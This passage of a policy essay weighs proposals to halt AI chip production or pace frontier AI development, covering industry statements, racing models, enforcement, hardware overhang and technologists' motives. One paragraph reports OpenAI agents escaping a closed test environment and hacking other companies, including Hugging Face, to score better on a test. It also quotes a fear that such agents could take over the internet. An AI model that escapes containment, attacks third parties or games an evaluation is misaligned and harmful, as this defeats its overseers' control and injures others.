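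Some of those proponents' allies thought the letter was too cautious. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it understated the danger of extinction.

Willison describes an earlier July letter in support of open models. Anthropic did not sign it. Knaan Harpaz considers open models the main reason to stop making AI chips.

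### Company leaders

The leaders of the AI companies went further than the employee letter in the autumn. A security failure that summer had alarmed several of them. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score better on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to Sam Altman, the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast progress, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

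On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought AI was now speeding up its own development and feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet.

Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Models can now deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed that even an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. His change of mind suggests that the 2023 survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now, although one executive's example doesn't show how many others have changed their views.

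Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

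*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes their responses. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed and promised to give outside evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to work out.

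Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test advanced models before release, and that Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models. Either plan might delay a dangerous model, but neither would limit how many chips a company could buy.

The leaders were also vague about how much they would slow down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of them had named a model they would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month, though Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

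More specific proposals followed at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief Amodei (2026) asked Congress for binding rules but still opposed a general pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in their Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all appealed for strict limits on the same day. According to the column, which also appears as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and wanted the government to have the power to block training. It also reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

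These are all training pauses, and none of them limits chips. Anthropic had also begun to follow its own advice by delaying the first stage of its next model's training by six weeks.

Some employees want stronger measures than their leaders do. Ya Libnan reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Two Anthropic employees had resigned by mid-September, warning about the race between companies or about too little spending on safety. Nobody has published a count of the colleagues who agree with them.

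Outside the companies, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted Amodei's view that careful management could make the risk small enough. He thought that even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate", and that the company pushed others to compete to build superintelligence by doing so itself.

### Pacing AI and halting hardware

A technologist who wants to control the pace of AI development could easily oppose a hardware halt. Amodei fears what might happen within a year, while a hardware halt would take several years to have its full effect. He also wants researchers to use the extra time to study powerful models, which takes computing power. For him, a short delay before each new model would take effect sooner and have fewer drawbacks.

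Others might see the two measures as complementary, because companies that broke a promise to slow down would still have no new chips to train on. The "technical tools" in the employee letter might include controls built into chips, like those Aguirre proposes, but the letter doesn't name any tools. Some people who want to stop training altogether might support a hardware halt as a way to enforce that. No survey has measured how many technologists hold either view.

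The chip industry has the most to lose, and it has objected to limits much milder than a halt. In January 2025, Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, criticized a planned cap on how many AI chips many countries could buy. That June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips should not have "kill switches", a position that would rule out the remote permission signals Aguirre and Buterin want.

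Those statements were about sales and built-in controls, not production, but a company that objects to a cap on its exports is very unlikely to agree to stop making its main product. Its engineers' views are harder to guess. They know best how a halt would work in practice, but they would be among the first to lose their jobs.

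## The arguments against a hardware halt, and the replies

Most published objections concern a training pause or a data center moratorium, because few critics have discussed stopping chip production. Some of these objections are weaker against a hardware halt, since officials can watch factories more easily than training runs, but others are stronger because chips have many uses besides AI.

### Rivals would go ahead

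Democratic senator Mark Warner said a moratorium "would be idiocy" on the day in March 2026 that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill to stop data center construction. He said it "simply means China is going to move quicker" (NOTUS, *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*). Amodei wants AI to advance more slowly, but he rejects a pause partly for the same reason. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote in November (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

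Warner was talking about American data centers. A halt at TSMC and ASML would also cut off most of China's supply of advanced chips. China would still have Huawei, which designs its own AI chips and has them made outside TSMC. Huawei accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If everyone else stopped adding compute and China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the rest of the world's in about two and a half years. China would probably need longer, because it has trouble making the fast memory and advanced machines that AI chips need. A halt without China could therefore last a few years before the United States lost its lead.

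Knaan Harpaz replies that China might join, because it is behind in chips and a mutual freeze would keep the gap from growing. But the writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei had made that easy to believe by also backing limits on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

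Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical model in May 2026 to test whether racing is in each country's interest. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. They base that figure on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it keeps control if it wins.

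A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses to a rival that keeps control, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). If either state loses control, both lose C. The last parameter, σ, is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small gain in speed greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes all and uncertainty is low (W = 1, σ = 0.1). Let a safe win be worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. A state that expects its rival to pause should therefore pause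 too if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

The paper's formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
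| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Above the second, both pause even if they don't trust each other. In between, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects its rival to do. Most people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If governments agreed, and believed the risk was 15%, they would at least have a reason to pause together.

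The model does not support the claim that a freeze suits the side that is behind. If one state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning, it should pause even against a racing rival once C is above 1.4, but the weaker state should join it only once C is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. But when both states "pause" in the model, one of them, probably the leader, still builds superintelligence safely. A hardware halt would delay both states and keep the leader from pulling away, a benefit to the follower that the model leaves out.

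The model also understates the appeal of racing to a government that doubts the danger, because it assumes that a less risky race brings less extra speed. Under the model, even a government that put the risk at 1% should join a pause if C were above 3.8. In reality, such a government would expect to gain a lot of speed at little risk, and would race.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a simpler game. Each player has ten units of wealth and can spend one to build AI, which may destroy everything. If it doesn't, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. When the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. The payoffs imply that players should always build if the chance is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. These thresholds are so high because losing to a rival is as bad for a player as extinction in this game, whereas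 Roussel and colleagues allow extinction to be much worse.

In both games, Warner's objection seems to depend on what governments believe about the danger. The objection is sound if governments fear each other more than they fear AI, as Trump seemed to when he answered Amodei's September call with "whoever wins AI wins." If they come to fear AI more, the main obstacle is distrust, and each would want to check that the other had stopped.

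### Whether anyone could enforce it

Brookings' 2023 reply to the pause letter, *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, is the best-known case that governments could not enforce a limit. It argued that officials could rarely detect a forbidden training run without a whistleblower. They would have to rely on companies and universities to report on themselves, and would struggle even to list who should report. Unlike nuclear materials, data and computing power are available to anyone and have countless legal uses. The essay also argued that lawsuits were likely, because no agency clearly had the authority to impose a moratorium and the First Amendment might protect a company's right to train on data.

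A production halt avoids much of this, because inspectors would watch a few factories and not need to know what anyone was training. The free speech argument is probably weaker too, since a ban on manufacturing doesn't restrict anyone's use of information. Very large amounts of computing power are also no longer easy to get. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so even officials enforcing a training pause would know which companies to inspect first.

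American export controls have tested whether governments can keep track of chips, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. It is also more than six times what Aguirre would allow a single AI system to use.

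In the largest smuggling case, prosecutors accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company that sent them on to China. Trade records suggest further smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because it covered only six months of government records and only chips that documents explicitly mentioned.

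Smuggling on this scale would seriously weaken a compute cap that depended on knowing where every chip was. It would matter much less under a full production halt, because smugglers could only move chips that already existed. A halt limited to AI accelerators would be harder to enforce, since TSMC also makes smartphone chips and inspectors would have to check what each production line was making. Inspectors could find China's fabs too, but closing them would require China's consent.

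A hardware halt also leaves existing chips in use. Chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and better algorithms keep reducing how many of them a developer needs. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 16- to 60-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, about 25 chips would be enough after three years. It is hard to believe that rate could last three years, but if progress came near it, officials would have to monitor small clusters, and Brookings' objection would apply again.

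People who think enforcement is hopeless often assume it must catch every violation. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* argues that an American cap on large training runs would probably be good even if enforcement was fairly weak at first and chip production continued. A hardware halt could also be worthwhile for some years by holding back the largest systems, but it could not permanently keep everyone from using a known method.

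### Medicine, science and everyday computing

The economic cost of a hardware halt depends greatly on which chips it covers. A halt to all chips, or to all faster ones, would affect almost every industry, while a halt to AI accelerators alone would do less damage and might help some other buyers. Epoch AI reports that the companies that make memory for AI chips also supply makers of phones, cars and game consoles, and that AI demand raised prices for all of them in 2025. If accelerator production stopped, some of that memory capacity would become available for other products.

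Scientists and doctors use accelerators too. Brookings named drug development, medical diagnosis and weather forecasting among the fields that a moratorium would hold back. Proponents of a halt reply that existing machines would keep running. They would at first, but Epoch AI estimates that data center chips typically last three to six years.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown so fast that most of it is new, so a halt would remove little computing power at first and much more later. Suppose the stock grew 2.6-fold a year before the halt and every chip lasted exactly five years. About 85% of the computing power would still be running after three years and 62% after four, but none after five. In practice, the decline would be more gradual. Some chips would fail early, and owners could keep others longer than they do now, since they often retire working chips only because better ones are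 available. Still, a complete halt lasting a decade would remove much of the existing computing power.

Even while the old machines last, hospitals and weather services would have to compete for them with AI laboratories, which can pay more. Governments could reserve capacity for medicine and science, but they would have to decide who deserved it. Users would also miss out on efficiency gains. Epoch AI reports that the amount of work leading chips do with the same electricity has been doubling about every 2.7 years.

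Software could make up for some of the missing hardware. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Some of the difference probably came from newer chips being better suited to the work, and a halt would end further gains of that kind. Gains from software would help hospitals and AI developers alike.

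A short halt to accelerators would therefore cost far less than a long halt to all chips, although Knaan Harpaz expects even the narrower halt to cause a recession. Whether either halt is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the halt would reduce that chance.

### Hardware overhang

Critics fear that a halt would create a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that lets AI jump ahead once a limit ends or someone finds a better method. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the halt, and when it ended they could suddenly apply them to far more compute, giving society less time to adjust than steady progress would.

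Researchers measure the combined effect of chips and algorithms as effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how much better algorithms have become at using it. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the world's installed compute grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would be about 422 times higher after three years without a halt (7.5 × 7.5 × 7.5). With a halt, only algorithms would improve, and it would be 27 times higher. When the halt ended, effective compute would therefore be about 16 times lower than it would have been without one.

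The world could make up the lost production at once only if somebody had stockpiled the missing chips or built enough factory capacity to make them quickly. If the fabs had simply stood idle, they would resume at about their old rate of production, and hardware would remain about three years behind where it would have been. Companies might build new fabs during the halt to prepare for its end, so governments would need to stop that too. Governments could also let production resume in steps, as Knaan Harpaz proposes, though companies would press them to move faster.

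The overhang is a stronger objection to the milder proposals. During a three-year training pause, chip production would continue, and developers would have about 16 times as much compute available at the end. A data center moratorium could have a similar effect if companies stored the chips they could not install.

The threefold rate for algorithms is at the low end of recent estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three earlier estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds higher rates than earlier work did, but ones broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

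The table combines several of these rates with the latest growth in installed compute, 2.6-fold a year. Its last column shows how long AI would take under a halt to make the progress in effective compute that it ordinarily makes in three years.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Effective compute after three years, no halt | Effective compute after three years, with a halt | Years needed with a halt to match three without |
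|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 141 times | 8 times | 7.1 |
| 3-fold | 475 times | 27 times | 5.6 |
| 6-fold | 3,800 times | 216 times | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 17,600 times | 1,000 times | 4.2 |
| 50-fold | 2.2 million times | 125,000 times | 3.7 |

The gap at the end is always a factor of about 18, because it depends only on the missing chips. The gap would be a factor of about 36 if installed compute grew 3.3-fold a year, its average since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. But the faster algorithms improve, the less a halt delays progress. If Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic improvement is right, three years of progress would take a little over four years under a halt.

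A halt might gain more time than that, because progress in algorithms may itself depend on having more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes may account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more when training uses more compute. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when training used 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. If most progress works like this, a halt would slow progress in algorithms as well as hardware.

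The evidence for this is limited. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to training runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. If AI systems can take over AI research, they might speed up progress on existing chips alone, though a lack of compute for experiments could hold them back.

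An overhang also exists already, because developers could use far more of the world's existing chips for a single training run. At the end of 2025, the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s. A developer using all of it for three months, at a third of its top speed, could train a system with over 100 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026. Nobody could gather and connect every chip, but even a tenth of them would allow a run ten times larger than Grok 4's. A halt to production would not prevent such a run, so anyone worried about a sudden jump would also want a compute cap.

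### Whether technology can be stopped

Another common objection is that people have never managed to stop a useful technology. Grace replies that people have often held useful technologies back. In the United States, regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organized a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Grace's list also includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning.

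Grace thinks cloning and the genetic editing of people are especially telling examples, because countries avoid them without an explicit agreement, even though the technology might make those countries more competitive. China imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies. Grace also argues that commercial pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

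None of these technologies is used as widely as computing. Nuclear energy comes closest, but a country that gives it up can get electricity from other sources, while computer chips have no substitute. Most of the restraints also either came before whole industries depended on the technology or were only partial. For example, companies still frack for gas and farmers still grow genetically modified crops.

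The list is therefore weak evidence that governments could stop all chip production. It is better evidence that they could halt only AI accelerators, which would restrict one use of computing and leave most others alone, much as the biologists' moratorium covered only certain experiments. But the biologists had no products to sell when they agreed to it, whereas the largest companies in the world now depend on accelerators. The examples show that governments and scientists can slow a valuable technology for decades, but not that anyone can do so after investors have committed trillions of dollars to it.

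### Power and surveillance

Any limit on AI gives somebody the power to enforce it, and critics fear that power will be misused. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised this objection to Amodei's November plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it. He also expected large companies to write the rules and use them to shut out newcomers.

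A hardware halt could shut out newcomers even if officials were honest. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a halt would freeze the supply of chips, so a new company could get them only by buying or renting from existing owners. The owners' position would become more valuable each year the halt lasted.

A proponent could reply that AI is already becoming more concentrated without a halt. The five companies' share of compute rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years. A halt might let them keep that power longer, but continued growth might give them even more, especially if one of them builds superintelligence first.

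A production halt needs less surveillance than the alternatives, because inspectors would monitor chip factories, not computer users. A compute cap like Aguirre's would involve remote controls on chips that people already own. Buterin's emergency brake would limit the danger of such controls, because nobody could use it against a single company or country.

But inspections might spread over time. If better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with a few thousand chips, and later with a few dozen, governments would have to inspect ever smaller machines or give up the limit. Critics who expect permanent surveillance are mostly assuming that the halt would be permanent. A fixed end date would reduce this risk, but governments often extend emergency powers.

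### The benefits people would lose

A halt would delay whatever good AI could do, and for some people the delay would be fatal. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his early warnings about superintelligence, makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." Everyone alive today will eventually die of aging or disease unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might bring that improvement.

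If people have 40 years left on average, and safe superintelligence would give them 400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%. In Bostrom's simplest model, the limit is 97%. He has said this doesn't make such a risk acceptable. His fuller models also include how fast safety improves, how good people's lives are, and whether extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He still finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

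A delay can still be worthwhile. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year would have about a 5% chance of missing the benefits if they came five years later. For that person, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about five percentage points. Older and sicker people are more likely to die during the delay, so they would need a larger reduction in risk.

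In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. He acknowledges that this leaves out the aim of protecting humanity's whole future, which would favor much more caution because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. One LessWrong reader objected that the paper assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it as a case for speed anyway. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a larger moral question and did not endorse that part as the whole answer.

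In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the conclusion, though he is one of the people it is supposed to help. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case for racing ahead "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, since he has lost relatives to diseases that became curable a few years later. But in the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that this did not justify taking "idle chances" with dangers that could threaten humanity.

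Much of this disagreement is about how much safer AI would become during a delay. Some researchers think they can learn to control powerful systems only by building them, in which case much of the delay from a hardware halt would be wasted. But Amodei has called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, The Indian Express reports. If he is right, researchers could make good use of several years with the chips and models they already have.

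In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system and a little extra time is most valuable. A hardware halt suits that plan poorly because it would slow the whole approach to superintelligence and could not produce a sudden, short pause at the end.

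## How proponents explain their unpopularity among technologists

People who want to halt or slow AI often think technologists reject the idea because of money, friendship, professional pride or a fear of speaking out alone. Some of these explanations fit what happened in 2026, but almost nobody has tested them. Most are about slowing AI in general, not about chip production. Several are specifically about AI safety researchers, who already fear AI and whose support proponents had expected.

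### The motives on Grace's list

In December 2022, Grace asked why people who thought AI might destroy humanity had put so little effort into slowing it down. Her examples of ways to slow AI include limiting hardware by regulating the production and trade of computing power. She had spent months collecting objections from people she talked to. Besides their arguments, she noticed eight motives that she considered less admirable or simply silly. The table pairs each motive with something we would expect to see if that motive matters.

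| Motive | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Hope of living to see AI's benefits, such as much longer lives | Older people oppose a delay more, because they are likelier to die before it ends |
| Discomfort at siding with Luddism | Technology enthusiasts accept a limit more readily when other enthusiasts propose it |
| The appeal of working out how minds work | Researchers who love the science oppose a halt even if they earn little from AI |
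| Dislike of obstructing other people's work | People prefer limits that developers choose to limits that outsiders impose |
| Association of slowing AI with sabotage or terrorism | Support rises when a question describes ordinary regulation |
| Treating any economic pressure as irresistible | People dismiss a delay of several years as readily as one of a few weeks |
| Belief that restraint is unheard of | Support rises after people learn about technologies that regulators held back |
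| A near-taboo on the subject | More people support a slowdown anonymously than in public |

Grace did not claim that these motives fully explained the neglect. She knew only her own part of the AI safety community, and she called her complaint about economic pressure "very possibly an unfair diagnosis."

Polls offer little evidence on whether technologists oppose a halt because they hope to live to see AI's benefits. Polls from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether older people are more worried about AI's pace, and they surveyed the public rather than technologists.

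The association with sabotage drove the angriest reactions to Branwen's essay in 2012 and to Yudkowsky's article in 2023. It also affects groups that reject sabotage. In late 2025, a critic blamed PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, after protesters interrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer. The critic then learned that the protesters belonged to a different group, Stop AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, replied that she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Nobody has measured how much support groups lose because of such mix-ups.

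Elon Musk has talked about AI as something nobody can stop. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him saying in June 2025 that he had held back for years, then realized that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather take part than watch. But Musk owns an AI company, so this belief suits his interests, and the quote doesn't show whether the belief or the interest came first.

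Grace also complained that people had a "can't do attitude" to slowing AI, like a friend who doesn't want to go to the beach and finds a new obstacle each time you remove one. Yet many of them had spent years on the enormous problem of making superhuman AI safe, and she thought they should be as ambitious about slowing it down. This is a fair criticism, although a researcher with a background in programming might reasonably expect to be more useful at technical work than at diplomacy.

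### Money

Knaan Harpaz, who proposed the halt to AI accelerators, points out that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Nvidia have invoked China when lobbying against regulation, and that their companies profit most from a continued race. Harpaz suggests treating their warnings as skeptically as we would treat a defense contractor's warnings about foreign threats.

Yudkowsky and Soares are suspicious of the China argument for another reason. They write that AI researchers now give it when people ask why they are building something so dangerous, but that nobody gave it when OpenAI began. They argue that anyone who truly feared both AI and a Chinese victory would at least suggest a treaty. Amodei has since met that standard with his September 2026 plan, which includes seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. People who don't run AI companies make the argument too.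 In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander called China "the biggest problem" for American regulation of AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders blames money for inaction in Congress. When he announced the data center moratorium bill in March 2026, he pointed to "$150 million and more" in campaign contributions and spending by political groups, NOTUS reports. If he is right, members of Congress who receive more of this money should oppose limits more than similar members who receive less. Even that pattern would be hard to interpret, since donors also choose politicians who already agree with them. Stronger evidence would be members changing their positions after receiving the money. Even if political spending explains politicians' views, it hardly explains why engineers oppose limits.

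Financial self-interest is one possible explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, but that quitting would change nothing because OpenAI or Google would build it anyway. By staying, the researcher earns six or seven figures and might end up on the winning side. Yudkowsky and Soares see "a grain of truth" in this story but think cynics make too much of it.

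If income were the main reason for opposition, academics and retired researchers should favor a halt more than company staff do. There is little evidence on whether they do. Pew found that university experts trust AI companies less than industry experts do, but it did not ask about a halt. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn publicly about AI after he left Google in 2023, which fits this explanation. But Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same months and had no company job to leave, so the rapid progress of AI that year may have persuaded them both.

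A theory based only on income does not easily explain the events of 2026, when the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress and more than a thousand of their employees asked for tools to control the pace. However, neither group asked for anything as costly as a hardware halt.

Income also gives some technologists more reason than others to oppose a given measure. A hardware halt would hurt chip designers immediately, but it could raise the value of the chips that cloud companies already own. If pay decides people's views, Nvidia's engineers should oppose a hardware halt more strongly than engineers who run data centers, but nobody has surveyed either group.

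Money can also change where people work without changing what they believe. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, to join Anthropic. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a magazine profile of her. In a long post explaining his decision, Carlsmith had written that companies like Anthropic are building technology that has a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. If the new salary had shaped his opinion of the danger, we would expect him to play it down, but he agrees with much of what proponents say about it.

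Rewards for building AI could distort the debate even if everyone in it were honest. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* says that arguments for building AI need closer scrutiny because the work pays so well, and that the few safety researchers have little time to write rebuttals. One of its examples is the claim that developers should use up hardware overhangs early to avoid sudden jumps later. This could explain why such an argument becomes popular, but it doesn't show whether the argument is correct.

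### Friendship and access

In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one happy community, where they went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI was like this. People worried about safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

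Alexander mostly defended the arrangement because the companies paid for good safety research and gave safety teams access to their newest models. He argued that if safety advocates turned against the companies, ordinary AI researchers might see those advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He also argued that shaming the companies would work best on those that cared most about safety, which would let firms that cared less, like Facebook, take the lead.

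Elmore is much more critical of the same friendships. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she called it very strange that activists and company staff mix socially, and compared it to climate activists dating oil executives. Effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore (2025) attributes most of its members' reasons for rejecting a pause to a desire to protect their reputation with the industry and their access to it.

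*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, AI Impacts' reply to Alexander, offers a gentler explanation. It argues that safety researchers and AI developers are close because both want a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for building it. On this account, they would get along even if no safety researcher took a company's money.

People who defended these ties sometimes called a campaign against AI progress "defection", a betrayal of colleagues. Grace objected to the word, arguing that many AI researchers fear the technology themselves and that none of them has a right to endanger everyone else. She wrote that anyone who expects the companies to retaliate should say so plainly and not treat caution as a moral failing. She added that even if safety researchers could not campaign without losing friends, plenty of other people could.

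If personal ties matter, people without them should be more willing to support a pause. Elmore says that younger and less involved members of the effective altruism forum like the idea about as much as the public does, and that the resistance comes from the core community around San Francisco. One forum member recalled that PauseAI had ranked very well the previous year in a vote on where to donate, although it narrowly missed the prize money. Both observations fit Elmore's explanation, but people in the core community may also know more about AI, and many of the voters may not have been technologists.

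Field's survey suggests that ties may affect safety researchers' actions more than their opinions. Most respondents favored waiting to build AGI, yet few safety researchers have campaigned for a delay.

### Fear of speaking out

In 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who goes by Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its views. They had talked with researchers, investors, politicians and others about a pause. They wrote that too many of these people thought it would be great if progress toward AGI stopped, but believed that was impossible and publicly argued for something milder in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying and said it made everyone who asked for a stop look like part of a tiny minority.

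Proponents also complained about how companies described the choice. Anthropic had adopted a policy of adding safeguards as its models became more capable, and according to Leahy and Gabe, Amodei used it to portray a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position. A research group had called its own similar policy a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. This framing could make a moratorium less popular, but nobody seems to have tested its effect on technologists.

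Several readers disagreed with the accusation. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most staff at AI companies and safety funders really wanted a stop, and worried that people would mistake honest disagreement for dishonesty.

If fear was keeping supporters quiet, support should rise once their colleagues speak up. The employee letter of July 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed it, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge". He meant that employees would now know that their colleagues were also worried, and that everybody else knew it too. thezvi took the letter as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought.

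The signature counts are less clear. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. There were 1,224 a day later, and Willison later counted 1,324, 17% more than on the first day. We might have expected a larger increase if many supporters had been waiting for others to sign first. But Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had already passed the petition around inside the companies, so hesitant people could have seen their colleagues' names before the public did. The anonymous signatures also suggest that some people were still afraid.

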